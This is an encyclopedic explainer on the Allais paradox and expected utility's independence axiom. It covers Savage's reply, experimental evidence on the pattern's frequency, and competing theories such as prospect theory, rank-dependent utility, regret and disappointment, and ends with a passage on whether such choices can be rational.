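# The Allais paradox and the independence axiom of expected utility theory

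## What did Allais ask, and how did Savage reply?

The Allais paradox is a pair of choices between gambles that the French economist Maurice Allais devised in 1952 and published in 1953. Many people make the two choices in a way that contradicts expected utility theory, the standard account of how a rational person chooses when outcomes are uncertain. Specifically, they violate one of its assumptions, the independence axiom. Allais offered the example as an argument about what a rational person may do. Most later researchers have used it as evidence of what people actually do, though a survey can show that a pattern of choice is common without showing that it is sensible.

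### Expected utility and the independence axiom

In this literature, a lottery is a list of possible outcomes, each with its probability. A certain gain counts as a lottery with a single outcome. A utility function, u, assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for better outcomes. The expected utility of a lottery is the sum of its outcomes' utilities, each multiplied by that outcome's probability. According to the theory, a rational person prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility.

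Utility need not rise in proportion to money. For someone whose utility is the square root of the sum in francs, a coin toss for 100 francs or nothing has an expected utility of ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5, while a certain 40 francs has a utility of about 6.3. This person takes the 40 francs, although the toss pays 50 on average. The theory can therefore explain ordinary caution by assuming that each additional franc adds less utility than the one before.

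Why should a rational person maximise expected utility at all? The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern gave the modern answer in 1947, when they derived the rule from conditions on preferences. Philippe Mongin, in *The Allais paradox* (2018), works with a later version that has three conditions. The person can rank any two lotteries, and does so transitively. The ranking is continuous, which means roughly that tiny changes in probability do not make it jump. Then comes the independence axiom: if you prefer one lottery to another, you still prefer it when both are mixed in the same proportion with any third lottery. In symbols, for lotteries p, q and r and any α strictly between 0 and 1:

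p ≻ q if and only if αp + (1 − α)r ≻ αq + (1 − α)r

Here ≻ denotes strict preference, and αp + (1 − α)r is the lottery that yields p with probability α and r otherwise. Preferences meet all three conditions if and only if the expected value of some utility function represents them. Anyone who rejects expected utility must therefore reject at least one of the three.

The independence axiom is easy to misread, as an example in *The Early Debates*, from the online history of economic thought HET Website, shows. One travel agency gives its customers a ticket to Paris, another gives a ticket to London, and you prefer Paris. Each agency then introduces a 20% chance that you get vouchers for London theatres instead of the ticket. The axiom requires you to still prefer the Paris agency. Theatre vouchers go well with a trip to London, but that is no reason to switch, because nobody receives both.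 A harder case replaces the vouchers with a film about Paris. A customer who has just missed a trip to Paris may watch it with disappointment, while one who missed London simply watches a film. Someone might switch agencies for that reason, and the axiom rules this out unless the disappointment counts as part of the outcome.

### The two choices

Allais put the following options to people, with amounts in francs. At the 1952 exchange rate, 100 million francs was worth about $285,000 and 500 million about $1.4 million, according to Heukelom's *A history of the Allais paradox* (2014).

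| | Safer option | Riskier option |
|---|---|---|
| First choice | A: 100 million for certain | B: 10% chance of 500 million, 89% chance of 100 million, 1% chance of nothing |
| Second choice | C: 11% chance of 100 million, 89% chance of nothing | D: 10% chance of 500 million, 90% chance of nothing |

The Allais pattern is to choose A in the first choice and D in the second. Suppose that an expected utility maximiser did this. Writing the amounts in millions, the preference for A over B means:

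u(100) > 0.10 u(500) + 0.89 u(100) + 0.01 u(0)

Subtracting 0.89 u(100) from both sides leaves:

0.11 u(100) > 0.10 u(500) + 0.01 u(0)

The preference for D over C means:

0.10 u(500) + 0.90 u(0) > 0.11 u(100) + 0.89 u(0)

Subtracting 0.89 u(0) from both sides leaves:

0.10 u(500) + 0.01 u(0) > 0.11 u(100)

The two results contradict each other whatever the shape of u, so the diminishing value of money cannot explain choosing both A and D. If we set u(0) at 0 and u(100) at 1, choosing A requires u(500) to be below 1.1, while choosing D requires it to be above 1.1. A person should choose A and C if the extra 400 million is worth very little to them, and B and D if it is worth a good deal.

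So far the contradiction is evidence against expected utility theory as a whole. To show that it involves the independence axiom in particular, Mongin restates the options using a lottery L, which gives a 10 in 11 chance of 500 million and otherwise nothing. Options A and B share an 89% chance of 100 million; in the remaining 11% of cases, A gives 100 million and B gives L. Options C and D share an 89% chance of nothing; in the remaining 11% of cases, C gives 100 million and D gives L. By the independence axiom, the shared 89% makes no difference, so both choices depend only on whether the person prefers 100 million or L, and that preference must be the same in both.

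This restatement also assumes that people treat a lottery over lotteries as equivalent to the one-stage lottery with the same final probabilities. Someone who rejected that assumption could choose A and D without violating independence. Most theorists have still blamed independence, and Mongin suspects that convenience is a major reason, since alternatives to expected utility are easier to build if the assumption about lotteries over lotteries is kept.

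Allais's example shows a common consequence effect, which is a change of preference when an outcome shared by both options is replaced by another shared outcome. Here, the 89% chance of 100 million becomes an 89% chance of nothing. A related pattern, the common ratio effect, is a change of preference when the winning chances of both options are scaled down by the same factor. Multiplying the winning chances in the certain 100 million and lottery L by 0.11 gives C and D, so someone who prefers the certain 100 million to L but prefers D to C shows the common ratio effect.

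### An argument about the "rational man"

The Centre National de la Recherche Scientifique, the French national research body, held a conference in Paris on the economics of risk from 12 to 17 May 1952. Nearly all the Americans there defended expected utility, most prominently the economist Paul Samuelson and the statistician Leonard Savage. Only three Frenchmen with engineering backgrounds, Allais, Massé and Morlat, opposed it.

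Hardly anyone at the meeting defended the theory as a description of behaviour. Mongin found only one sustained attempt in the proceedings, by the economist Milton Friedman, and it was unsuccessful. Samuelson called the theory "rather insignificant" as an explanation of what people actually do. The dispute was about whether a rational person should follow the theory, and Allais told the participants that the problem lay "here and nowhere else". Heukelom instead argues that the two sides never found common ground because Allais treated each axiom as an empirical claim that observation could refute, while Savage dealt in generalised characterisations. The recorded speeches fit Mongin's reading better, though Allais did think that observation could help settle what is rational.

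The proceedings do not contain the paradox itself, but Morlat offered a similar example in which the prizes ranged from 1,000 francs to a million and the worst outcome was the guillotine. Both lotteries in his first pair included a 48% chance of winning 1,000 francs. In the second pair, this was replaced by a 48% chance of execution. Morlat reported that many reasonable people would accept an extra 1% risk of death for a chance at the million only in the second pair, where death was already about as likely as not. No option in his example is certain, so a taste for certainty cannot fully explain these choices.

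According to Dietrich, Staras and Sugden (2020), in *Savage's response to Allais as Broomean reasoning*, Allais put two hypothetical choices to Savage during a lunch break at a conference in Paris. Savage's answers violated an axiom of the theory he had come to present. Allais wrote up his case that summer and published it in 1953, both in the conference proceedings and in an *Econometrica* article whose title refers to "rational man" facing risk. Its inclusion in the proceedings misled later readers into thinking that he had presented the paradox at the conference.

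Mongin reconstructs the article's argument in four steps. First, everyone agrees that expected utility fails for the "real man", so the only open question is whether it holds for the "rational man". Second, a set of axioms cannot settle that question, because one can also ask whether a rational person must obey the axioms. Third, Allais's abstract definition of rationality requires only an ordering of one's options, the use of objective probabilities where they exist, and a preference for any lottery that gives a better chance of reaching each level of gain. Expected utility does not follow from these requirements. The fourth step therefore turns to what Allais called the experimental definition of rationality, which is based on observing the choices of people whom everyone accepts as rational. The paradox belongs to this step, and Allais held that such people, if very prudent, choose A and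 D.

He gave two reasons why they might. The first is the value of certainty. Option A guarantees a fortune, and a prudent person may refuse to risk it even though B is worth more on average (139 million against 100 million). The second choice offers no guarantee, so the same person can sensibly go by the average, which is 50 million for D and 11 million for C. The second reason, which he gave for a similar example, is that chances complement one another. The value of 11 chances in a hundred of winning 100 million depends on whether the other 89 chances bring the same prize or nothing, because if they bring the same prize, the win is certain.

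Samuelson had already given the conference a reply to this thought. Suppose that a first draw decides whether you receive the shared lottery r or go on to a choice between p and q. Your choice matters only if r does not come up, so r is irrelevant to it. Allais answered that Samuelson was judging the options after part of the uncertainty had been resolved, whereas the person has to choose while all of it remains, and what is on offer then is the combination of chances. Much of the later argument over independence is about which of these standpoints a rational person should take.

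Mongin concludes that if rationality means consistency among choices, caring about certainty is like a taste, neither rational nor irrational. Allais's reasons can then show that the Allais pattern is not irrational, but not that maximising expected utility is irrational, although Allais was plainly tempted by that stronger conclusion. The weaker conclusion was enough to answer opponents who claimed that their axioms followed from the very idea of rational choice. A weakness of Allais's procedure is that he picked the rational people himself, largely from among decision theorists and his own students.

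### Savage's hundred tickets

Savage began his reply, in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), by admitting that he had made the same choices himself. Shown the two choices, with prizes of $500,000 and $2,500,000, he had immediately preferred A to B and D to C, and he still felt drawn to both preferences. He explained that in the first choice, the chance of a very large fortune did not seem to make up for even a small risk of ending with nothing. In the second, the chances of winning looked nearly equal, so the larger prize seemed the better bet.

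Then he imagined a draw from 100 numbered tickets:

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| B | $0 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| C | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 |
| D | $0 | $2,500,000 | $0 |

Tickets 12 to 100 pay the same under A as under B, and the same under C as under D. Only tickets 1 to 11 can make a difference, and for those tickets both choices are between $500,000 for certain and a 10 in 11 chance of $2,500,000. Savage found that he preferred the certain $500,000, so he kept A, switched from D to C, and wrote that he had "corrected an error".

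The principle here is the sure-thing principle, under which a result that two options share should not affect the choice between them. Savage illustrated it with a businessman deciding whether to buy a property before a presidential election. The man would buy if he knew that the Republican would win, and also if he knew that the Democrat would win, so he should buy now. Dietrich and colleagues note that Savage meant this as an informal principle, plain to people who know no decision theory, and used it to justify the formal axiom he called P2. P2 is the counterpart for events of the independence axiom, which concerns only probabilities, and participants in the 1952 debate often failed to distinguish the two.

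Savage compared the problem to a man buying a car who is tempted to add a radio because the extra cost seems small next to the price of the car. The man then realizes that if he already owned the car, he would never spend $93.85 on a radio for it, and sees his mistake. *The Noble Savage* (2010), a post on the economist Steven Landsburg's blog The Big Questions, reproduces the passage. The comparison is apt because in both cases a large shared background makes a difference look smaller than it is. But it assumes that the view without the background is the true one, which Allais denied. The principle also does not determine which preference to give up, since Savage could have satisfied it equally well by keeping D and giving up A.

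In 1972 the economist Ole Hagen objected to Savage's table. Allais had specified only probabilities, which fit many arrangements of the tickets. If D's ten winning tickets are moved from 2–11 to 91–100, its chances stay the same, but the two choices no longer match once their shared results are struck out. The sure-thing principle then doesn't rule out picking A and D. Mongin thinks that this makes Savage's reasoning specious, which seems too strong. People who care only about the probabilities of the prizes have no reason to care which tickets win, so if they prefer C to D under one arrangement, they should prefer it under all of them. Hagen's objection does show that Savage needed the extra premise that only these probabilities matter. Allais would have found that premise hard to reject, since he too described his lotteries by their probabilities alone.

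Dietrich and colleagues defend Savage's reversal as genuine reasoning. He looked at the options in a way that seemed right to him, and a new preference followed, without his ordering himself to obey an axiom. They also argue that his case does not justify economists in treating other people's Allais patterns as mistakes, because the same steps may not seem right to those people.

### Does reflection bring other people round?

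Savage's reversal is the testimony of one man with a theory at stake. Several experimenters have since given ordinary subjects a chance to reconsider.

Kenneth MacCrimmon (1968) recruited 38 business people and presented the choices as investments that depended on a draw from 100 balls, much like Savage's tickets. About 40% chose the Allais pattern at first, so laying out the shared results does not by itself eliminate the pattern. His subjects then read two written answers, supposedly from earlier participants, one defending each side, and said which they accepted. Their responses were mixed, and shifted towards the axiom only in the face-to-face interviews that followed. The interviewer may have persuaded them while trying to check that they understood the argument.

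Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky (1974) dropped the interview for that reason. Their subjects answered Allais's questions, read an argument against their choices, whether they had obeyed the axiom or broken it, and then chose again. In the final round, 17 of the 29 chose the Allais pattern. This counts against Savage, although the 17 may include people converted by the argument for breaking the axiom as well as people who had broken it from the start and stood firm. The subjects also had no money at stake, and repeating their first answers took the least effort.

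In a further experiment, Slovic and Tversky had new subjects rate the arguments before making any choices. These subjects tended to rate Allais's side higher but then chose in line with expected utility. Slovic and Tversky did not know how to reconcile the two results. Herbert Moskowitz (1974) let his subjects discuss the arguments among themselves, which introduced group pressure. Choices shifted towards expected utility, but a sizeable group kept to the Allais pattern.

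*When Choices Are Mistakes* (Nielsen and Rehbeck, 2022) is the most careful test of Savage's claim. It asked 110 subjects, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University, whether they wanted various rules to choose between lotteries for them, with real money at stake. The rules appeared as diagrams of coloured circles. One was the independence axiom. Another was its reverse, under which someone who prefers p to q must prefer the mixture containing q, and it was included to detect people who would agree to anything. Of the subjects, 83% adopted independence and 14% adopted its reverse. The subjects then chose between actual lotteries, and 75% of those who had adopted independence broke it at least once. Subjects then saw each of their conflicts on the screen and could change their lottery choices, drop the rule, or leave both unchanged. Nielsen and Rehbeck also ran a shorter version online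 with 500 people.

| Rule in conflict with the choices | Violations | Left the conflict standing | Changed lottery choices to fit | Dropped the rule | Changed choices, conflict remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence, laboratory | 96 | 47% | 34% | 16% | 3% |
| Reverse of independence, laboratory | 29 | 38% | 24% | 28% | 10% |
| Independence, online | 471 | 40% | 31% | 24% | 5% |
| Reverse of independence, online | 216 | 41% | 31% | 22% | 6% |

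The percentages are shares of violations, and one subject could commit several. Across all six axioms they studied, Nielsen and Rehbeck found that people who resolved a conflict usually changed their lottery choices, and they concluded that many violations are mistakes by the person's own standards. The evidence for that conclusion is weaker for independence. In the laboratory, the most common response was to leave the conflict unresolved. Online, people changed their choices to fit the absurd rule just as often as to fit the sensible one, so it is hard to tell whether they were correcting an error or following whatever rule was on the screen. Online subjects who scored below average on a test of cognitive reflection were also about twice as likely to change their choices as to drop independence (36% against 17%), while those who scored above average were about equally likely to do either.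 If careful thought led people to Savage's conclusion, one would expect the opposite, though Nielsen and Rehbeck warn against reading much into a correlation.

The results support Savage more on another of the six rules, branch independence, which requires that replacing a lottery shared by both options with another shared lottery leave the preference unchanged. This is the form of the requirement closest to Allais's example. When subjects' choices conflicted with this rule, they changed their choices in 55% of cases and never simply dropped the rule, but there were only 22 violations.

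This design can also steer people. Subjects committed themselves to a rule before they saw what following it would make them give up. They then read an on-screen explanation of which choice the rule implied, but no argument for breaking it like the one Slovic and Tversky supplied. Subjects who had declined the rule at the outset were never asked to reconsider, so the count left out the people most likely to reject it on principle. Nielsen and Rehbeck reply that their subjects faced a conflict between two of their own decisions, with no expert telling them what to think, and could resolve it either way.

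*Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) reports a modified version of the experiment, which found that the worry about bias was justified. About a quarter of participants violated an axiom in a way that could be clearly interpreted, and nearly 70% of these violations were intentional. That figure pools four axioms, including branch independence, so the share of intentional violations in Allais's own choice problems could be higher or lower.

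## How often do people choose this way, and what explains it?

Across published experiments, the share of people who show the Allais pattern ranges from about 3% to over 60%. Allais made the first count with a questionnaire in 1952, in which 46% of about 100 respondents he had selected violated expected utility. Bertrand Munier gave a higher figure in a 1991 article quoted by the economics blog Conversable Economist, reporting that about 65% of the colleagues and students Allais questioned chose as Savage had. The questionnaire contained several problems, so the two figures may count different things, and neither comes from a random sample. Small studies between 1968 and 1979 found rates from 27% to 61%.

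In 1979 the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky, in *Prospect Theory*, swapped Allais's fortunes for sums below the monthly income of a typical Israeli family. Their 72 respondents made two hypothetical choices, in Israeli pounds:

| | Safer option | Riskier option |
|---|---|---|
| First choice | 2,400 for certain (82% chose this) | 33% chance of 2,500, 66% chance of 2,400, 1% chance of nothing |
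| Second choice | 34% chance of 2,400 | 33% chance of 2,500 (83% chose this) |

Kahneman and Tversky reported that 82% of participants made the popular choice in one problem, 83% made it in the other, and 61% made both. The 61% cannot be quite right, because the first two shares must overlap by at least 65%. Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko (2022) noticed the discrepancy while reviewing 81 experiments from 29 studies in *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox*, and suggested a rounding or reporting error. With either figure, most participants showed the pattern even though the sums were not life-changing.

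### Where the pattern appears, vanishes and reverses

A draft of the review lists 83 experiments. Blavatskyy and colleagues compared the Allais pattern (A and D) with its reverse (B and C), which violates the independence axiom just as much. The Allais pattern was significantly more common in 38 experiments and the reverse in 17, while 28 showed no clear difference. The examples below come from Conlisk (1989), Huck and Müller (2012), Fan (2002), Starmer (1992) and Baillon and colleagues (2016). The third column gives the chances that option B pays the top prize and that it pays nothing.

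| Experiment | Top prize (2010 dollars) | Top prize / nothing in B | Allais pattern | Reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conlisk, standard wording | 8.8 million, hypothetical | 10% / 1% | 43.6% | 6.8% |
| Conlisk, lotteries in three steps | 8.8 million, hypothetical | 10% / 1% | 10.8% | 17.0% |
| Huck and Müller, Dutch public | 5.7 million, hypothetical | 10% / 1% | 33.9% | 15.5% |
| Huck and Müller, Dutch public | 28, hypothetical | 10% / 1% | 15.4% | 5.8% |
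| Huck and Müller, Dutch public | 28, real | 10% / 1% | 18.5% | 7.1% |
| Fan, middle prize a fifth of the top prize | 6, real | 10% / 1% | 4.0% | 7.4% |
| Fan, middle prize nine-tenths of the top prize | 6, real | 10% / 1% | 27.2% | 10.4% |
| Starmer | 17, real | 10% / 10% | 8.9% | 27.4% |
| Baillon and colleagues | 23, real | 20% / 25% | 3.2% | 56.2% |

Larger prizes make the pattern more common. By the review's estimates, a tenfold increase in the top prize adds roughly 4 percentage points when the money is hypothetical and 11 when it is real. Huck and Müller's two small-stakes groups suggest that the size of the prize matters more than whether the experimenter pays it. Across all the real-money experiments combined, the reverse pattern is slightly more common, but those experiments also tended to use small prizes and unusual probabilities.

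Describing each option as a plain list of probabilities, instead of in stages or as frequencies, adds about 13 points. The gap between the prizes also matters. When the top prize is barely larger than the certain one, people have little reason to gamble in the first choice, so more of them choose A.

The reversals come from how Allais divided the chances. His option B takes 11 percentage points away from the middle prize and gives 10 of them to the top prize and 1 to nothing. The second choice is therefore between an 11% chance of the middle prize and a 10% chance of the top one. Those chances look almost alike, so people go for the bigger prize. Baillon and colleagues divided the chances more evenly, so their second choice was between a 45% chance of the middle prize and a 20% chance of the top one. That difference is easy to see, and most subjects chose B first and C second.

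The paradox's reputation seems to rest partly on the particular probabilities Allais used. In *Connecting Common Ratio and Common Consequence Preferences*, McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2026) split the reviewed experiments by whether they used those probabilities. The Allais pattern was more common than its reverse by an average of 17 percentage points in the 34 experiments that did, while the reverse was more common by 3 points in the other 47.

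### Real preferences or noisy choices?

People who face the same choice twice often answer differently, and these random errors can look like a preference. This problem is greatest for the common ratio effect. The second choice scales down both options' chances of winning, which also shrinks the difference in expected utility between them and makes errors more likely. Suppose everyone truly prefers the safer option in both choices, but picks it 80% of the time in the first and 60% in the second. If the errors are independent, 32% of people will choose safe then risky and only 12% risky then safe, which looks like a common ratio effect even though everyone's true preferences obey the axiom.

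In *Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks*, McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2024) tried to avoid this by asking 900 people what sum would make two options equally attractive. They found no systematic common ratio preference. Allais's pair is less prone to the problem, because under expected utility theory the difference in expected utility between A and B equals the difference between C and D. But the problem can still arise, since McGranaghan and colleagues found in their 2026 experiment that noise affected the first choice more than the second.

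Two groups have since responded to the 2024 result. In *Common Ratio and Common Consequence Effects Arise from True Preferences*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and colleagues had 115 Zurich students make each choice 11 times and recorded how long they took. Students gave the same answer all 11 times in only 42% of cases. The method relies on people deciding faster when one option is clearly better for them. If a person chose X at least as often as Y when we count only choices made within a time limit, and this holds for every possible limit, then X must have the higher utility in every model from a very broad class that fits the data. This test identified a preference in nearly 90% of cases.

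Based on those preferences, the common ratio effect persisted in all three sets of lotteries, and the common consequence effect in two of the three. In one of those two, 52% of the students preferred the riskier option when neither option was certain, compared with 37% when the alternative was a sure gain. The third set showed no such difference (31% compared with 33%). So noise does not explain the whole pattern, though the evidence for Allais's original effect comes from three sets of lotteries and one sample of students.

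Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*, object that valuations can be biased as well. They propose counting an effect only when more than half of people pick the safer option in the first choice and more than half pick the riskier one in the second. By that standard, 41% of 143 past common ratio experiments show the effect and 7% show its reverse. In the 2024 data the figures are 10% each. They also simulated a chooser who follows prospect theory, whose preference reversed in only 383 of 3,645 combinations of prizes and probabilities. An experimenter who picks these numbers arbitrarily will therefore miss the effect most of the time, even in people prone to it.

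The 2026 experiment by McGranaghan and colleagues tested a wider range of lotteries on 2,102 people recruited online. It varied two quantities: the share of the probability that the two options do not have in common, and the chance that the riskier option pays out within that share. In Allais's version these are 11% and 10 in 11. Close to those values, people leaned towards the Allais pattern. When the riskier option's chance of paying fell to 30%, they leaned strongly the other way. People's valuations and their direct choices both showed this. Individuals also differed a great deal, and the most common combination of preferences accounted for only 15% of observations. The Allais pattern thus looks like a real preference that some people have about some lotteries, which is a problem for theories designed to produce it everywhere.

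### Prospect theory and the certainty effect

Kahneman and Tversky explained their results by the certainty effect, in which people give too little weight to outcomes that are merely probable compared with outcomes that are certain. In a common ratio problem, 80% of 95 respondents preferred 3,000 pounds for certain to an 80% chance of 4,000, but 65% preferred a 20% chance of 4,000 to a 25% chance of 3,000. When the outcomes were losses, 92% preferred an 80% chance of losing 4,000 to losing 3,000 for certain, so a general liking for certainty cannot explain the choices about both gains and losses.

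The effect also shows up in insurance. Kahneman and Tversky described a policy at half the usual premium. If damage occurred, the customer had a 50% chance of paying the other half and receiving full cover, and a 50% chance of getting the premium back and bearing the loss. They asked 95 Stanford students to imagine that they found ordinary cover barely worth its price, and 80% declined the cheaper policy. Expected utility theory with diminishing value of money implies that they should have preferred it. People apparently value halving a risk less than eliminating the half that remains.

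Prospect theory, their proposed replacement, changes the calculation in two ways. A value function v applies to gains and losses instead of total wealth, and a decision weight π(p) takes the place of each probability p. With v(0) set at 0, the popular first choice in the 2,400/2,500 problem means:

v(2,400) > π(0.66) v(2,400) + π(0.33) v(2,500)

Moving the first term on the right to the left gives:

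[1 − π(0.66)] v(2,400) > π(0.33) v(2,500)

The popular second choice means:

π(0.33) v(2,500) > π(0.34) v(2,400)

Together these imply that 1 − π(0.66) is greater than π(0.34), so the weights of 0.66 and 0.34 sum to less than 1, although the probabilities sum to 1. The shortfall reflects the extra weight people give to certainty. Going from a 99% to a 100% chance of winning increases the weight much more than going from 33% to 34%.

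Weighting each probability separately, however, can give a plainly inferior lottery the higher score. Suppose that a 10% chance has a weight of 0.15 and a 20% chance a weight of 0.25, in line with the theory's assumption that people overweight small chances, and that value equals money. A 20% chance of 100 then scores 25. A lottery with a 10% chance of 100 and another 10% chance of 99 scores 15 + 14.85 = 29.85. The second lottery has the same overall chance of winning and sometimes pays less, but it scores higher because its two 10% chances have a combined weight of 0.30, compared with 0.25 for a single 20% chance. Kahneman and Tversky assumed that people discard plainly inferior options before weighing the rest, which prevents such choices but doesn't fix the weighting rule that favors them.

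The strongest experimental evidence against prospect theory is the reversal of the common consequence effect when the numbers differ from Allais's. With its usual weighting function, the theory implies the ordinary effect at every combination of probabilities that McGranaghan and colleagues tried.

An attraction to certainty is hard to tell apart from a dislike of zero, because a certain gain removes any chance of ending up with nothing. Incekara-Hafalir, Kim and Stecher (2020) separated the two in the laboratory and found support for the dislike of zero but "weak to nonexistent" evidence for the certainty effect. A zero outcome isn't necessary for the Allais pattern, though. Weber (2007), in *The effects of losses and event splitting on the Allais paradox*, subtracted $249 from every outcome, which turned a sure $250 into a sure $1 and nothing into a loss of $249. No option involved a zero,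 yet 47% of her subjects still shifted in Allais's direction, against 13% in reverse. They may have been avoiding a loss instead of avoiding zero.

### Rank-dependent utility

Rank-dependent utility, which the economist John Quiggin proposed in 1982, keeps the idea of distorted probabilities but applies the distortion to the chance of getting at least a given outcome. List the outcomes from worst, x₁, to best, xₙ. The value of the lottery is then:

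V = u(x₁) + Σ w(probability of xᵢ or better) × [u(xᵢ) − u(xᵢ₋₁)], summed from i = 2 to n

The weighting function w rises from w(0) = 0 to w(1) = 1. You start with the utility of the worst outcome, then add the increase in utility from each outcome to the next better one, multiplied by w(p), where p is the probability of doing at least that well. If w(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. Tversky and Kahneman (1992) built the same fix into cumulative prospect theory, a new version of their earlier theory.

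Take w(p) = p² and give nothing, 100 million and 500 million francs utilities of 0, 1 and 2. Allais's four options score as follows:

| Option | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | w(1) × 1 | 1 |
| B | w(0.99) × 1 + w(0.10) × 1 = 0.9801 + 0.01 | 0.9901 |
| C | w(0.11) × 1 | 0.0121 |
| D | w(0.10) × 1 + w(0.10) × 1 = 0.01 + 0.01 | 0.02 |

This person chooses A and D. An expected utility maximiser with the same utilities would choose B and D, since B has an expected utility of 1.09. The choices differ because squaring lowers the weight by 1 − 0.9801, or about 0.02, when the chance falls from 100% to 99%, but by only 0.0021 when it falls from 11% to 10%. Plainly worse lotteries can no longer score higher, since improving the chance of reaching any outcome can only raise the score. The philosopher Lara Buchak later defended such weighting as rational.

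Event-splitting, which means listing one outcome as two separate chances, is a problem for the rank-dependent explanation. Weber, for example, describes option C as a 10% chance of $1 million, a 1% chance of $1 million and an 89% chance of nothing. The chance of getting at least $1 million is still 11%, so the rank-dependent score stays the same. Yet several experimenters have found that splitting the options in the second choice reduces or removes the Allais pattern.

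To test whether splitting works only by exposing the shared 89%, as Savage's tickets do, Weber split the options so that none of their parts were easy to match up. The pattern still disappeared. The psychologist Michael Birnbaum had already found that splitting only the safer option removed the pattern, while splitting only the riskier one, which makes the shared part most obvious, did not. He favours a theory in which each worse outcome on the list takes some weight from each better one, so the way the list is divided matters. Splitting does not always remove the pattern, as MacCrimmon's experiment showed, but rank-dependent utility implies that it can never do so.

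### Fanning out

The economist Mark Machina looked for a general shape behind the violations instead of a particular weighting rule. In *Choice Under Uncertainty*, he draws every lottery over three fixed prizes as a point in a triangle. The horizontal position gives the probability of the worst prize, the vertical position gives the probability of the best, and the remaining probability belongs to the middle prize. Option A is at (0, 0), B at (0.01, 0.10), C at (0.89, 0) and D at (0.90, 0.10). The moves from A to B and from C to D are the same, 0.01 to the right and 0.10 up.

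An indifference curve joins lotteries that a person finds equally good. Under expected utility these curves are parallel straight lines, and the steeper they are, the more the person dislikes risk. The line from A to B has a slope of 10. Someone whose curves are steeper prefers A to B and, because the curves are parallel, also prefers C to D.

Machina proposed that the indifference curves fan out, getting steeper as the lotteries get better. Near A, where a fortune is guaranteed, their slope is above 10, so the person chooses the safer option. Near C, where the most likely result is winning nothing, the slope is below 10, so the same person takes the gamble. This would also explain the common ratio effect, because scaling down the chances of winning moves both options towards the corner where the person is certain to win nothing.

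Choosing B and C instead requires indifference curves that become flatter towards the better lotteries. Most of Baillon and colleagues' subjects chose B and C, and Starmer's subjects chose that pair three times as often as A and D. A hypothesis that works near Allais's numbers but fails elsewhere in the triangle describes only one region of it.

### Regret and disappointment

Two further theories leave the probabilities unchanged but redefine what counts as a result. In regret theory, which Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden set out in 1982, people compare what they get with what the other option would have paid. Crucially, the theory assumes that larger misses cause disproportionately more regret. For example, getting nothing instead of 100 million might count 1 against an option, getting 100 million instead of 500 million might count 0.09, and getting nothing instead of 500 million might count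 1.3, which is more than the other two combined.

In the first choice, B has a 1% chance of a miss of size 1, so the count against it is 0.010. A has a 10% chance of a miss of size 0.09, so the count against it is 0.009, and the person chooses A. If separate draws settle C and D, there is an 8.9% chance that only D wins, a 9.9% chance that only C wins and a 1.1% chance that both win. The count against C is 0.089 × 1.3 + 0.011 × 0.09, or about 0.117, and the count against D is 0.099. The person therefore chooses D after choosing A, which is the Allais pattern.

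If both lotteries use the same numbered tickets, C wins whenever D does, so the large miss cannot happen. The comparison is again 0.009 against 0.010, and the person switches to C. The theory therefore implies that the pattern should fade under a shared draw, but many of MacCrimmon's subjects still showed it. Where it does fade, regret may not be the reason, because a table of tickets also splits the outcomes.

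Disappointment theory, which David Bell proposed in 1985, compares an outcome with what the same lottery led the person to expect. A simple version subtracts a fraction of the average shortfall below expectation from expected utility. Let the fraction be 0.6 and the utilities of nothing, 100 million and 500 million be 0, 1 and 1.2. Option A carries no risk of disappointment and scores 1. Option B has an expected utility of 1.01, but someone who ends with nothing falls far short of that, and the penalty reduces B's score to 0.9986. In the second choice, expectations are low under both options, so the penalties are similar, and C scores 0.051 while D scores 0.055. Unlike regret, disappointment does not depend on which tickets win, so it can explain why people still choose this way when a single draw settles both options.

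Bell's theory does badly on another test. McGranaghan and colleagues offered people a sure sum, a gamble, and a mixture that gave the sure sum with some probability and the gamble otherwise. In one example, the sure sum is $27, the gamble is a 90% chance of $35, and the mixture gives a 90% chance of $27, a 9% chance of $35 and a 1% chance of nothing. Bell's theory implies that people who dislike disappointment should also dislike such mixtures, because a mixture can disappoint them and a sure sum can't. Across most of the probabilities in the experiment, people on average liked the mixtures, and liked them more as the gamble became less likely to pay out. McGranaghan and colleagues offer a model in which people trade off the total chance of winning something against the expected value of the winnings. The model reproduces the most common pattern in their data, but they designed it after seeing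 those data.

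## Can these choices be rational, and what would that mean for preventing extinction?

The philosophers John Broome and Lara Buchak have defended the Allais pattern in incompatible ways. Broome's *Weighing Goods* (1991) keeps the independence axiom and argues that someone who chooses A and D may not be breaking it. Buchak's *Risk and Rationality* (2013) accepts that such a person breaks the axiom but denies that rationality requires obeying it. If Buchak is right, a rational person may give extra weight to the worst possible outcomes. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew has argued that, with this extra weight, the reasoning for preventing human extinction could instead support hastening it.

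### Two ways of ending with nothing

Someone who ends with nothing under option B has turned down a certain 100 million francs. Someone who ends with nothing under D has turned down only an 11% chance of it. On Broome's approach, these may be two different outcomes. If we write 0* for nothing after refusing a certain fortune, the preference for A over B means:

0.11 u(100) > 0.10 u(500) + 0.01 u(0*)

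The choice of D over C involves only plain nothing, so it still requires u(500) to be above 1.1 when u(0) is 0 and u(100) is 1. The contradiction disappears if 0* is sufficiently worse than 0, and how much worse it has to be depends on the person's u(500). If u(500) is 1.11, u(0*) has to be below −0.1. If u(500) is 1.2, u(0*) has to be below −1, so getting nothing after refusing the fortune has to be further below plain nothing than the fortune is above it.

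Regret and disappointment theories make similar adjustments to describe behaviour. As a defence of rationality, though, redescribing outcomes looks too easy. Suppose a man prefers tea to coffee, coffee to milk, and milk to tea. If he counts tea chosen over coffee and tea turned down for milk as different outcomes, his preferences are no longer circular. Filipović notes in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes* that Broome himself saw that the requirements of rationality become vacuous if people may redescribe outcomes freely.

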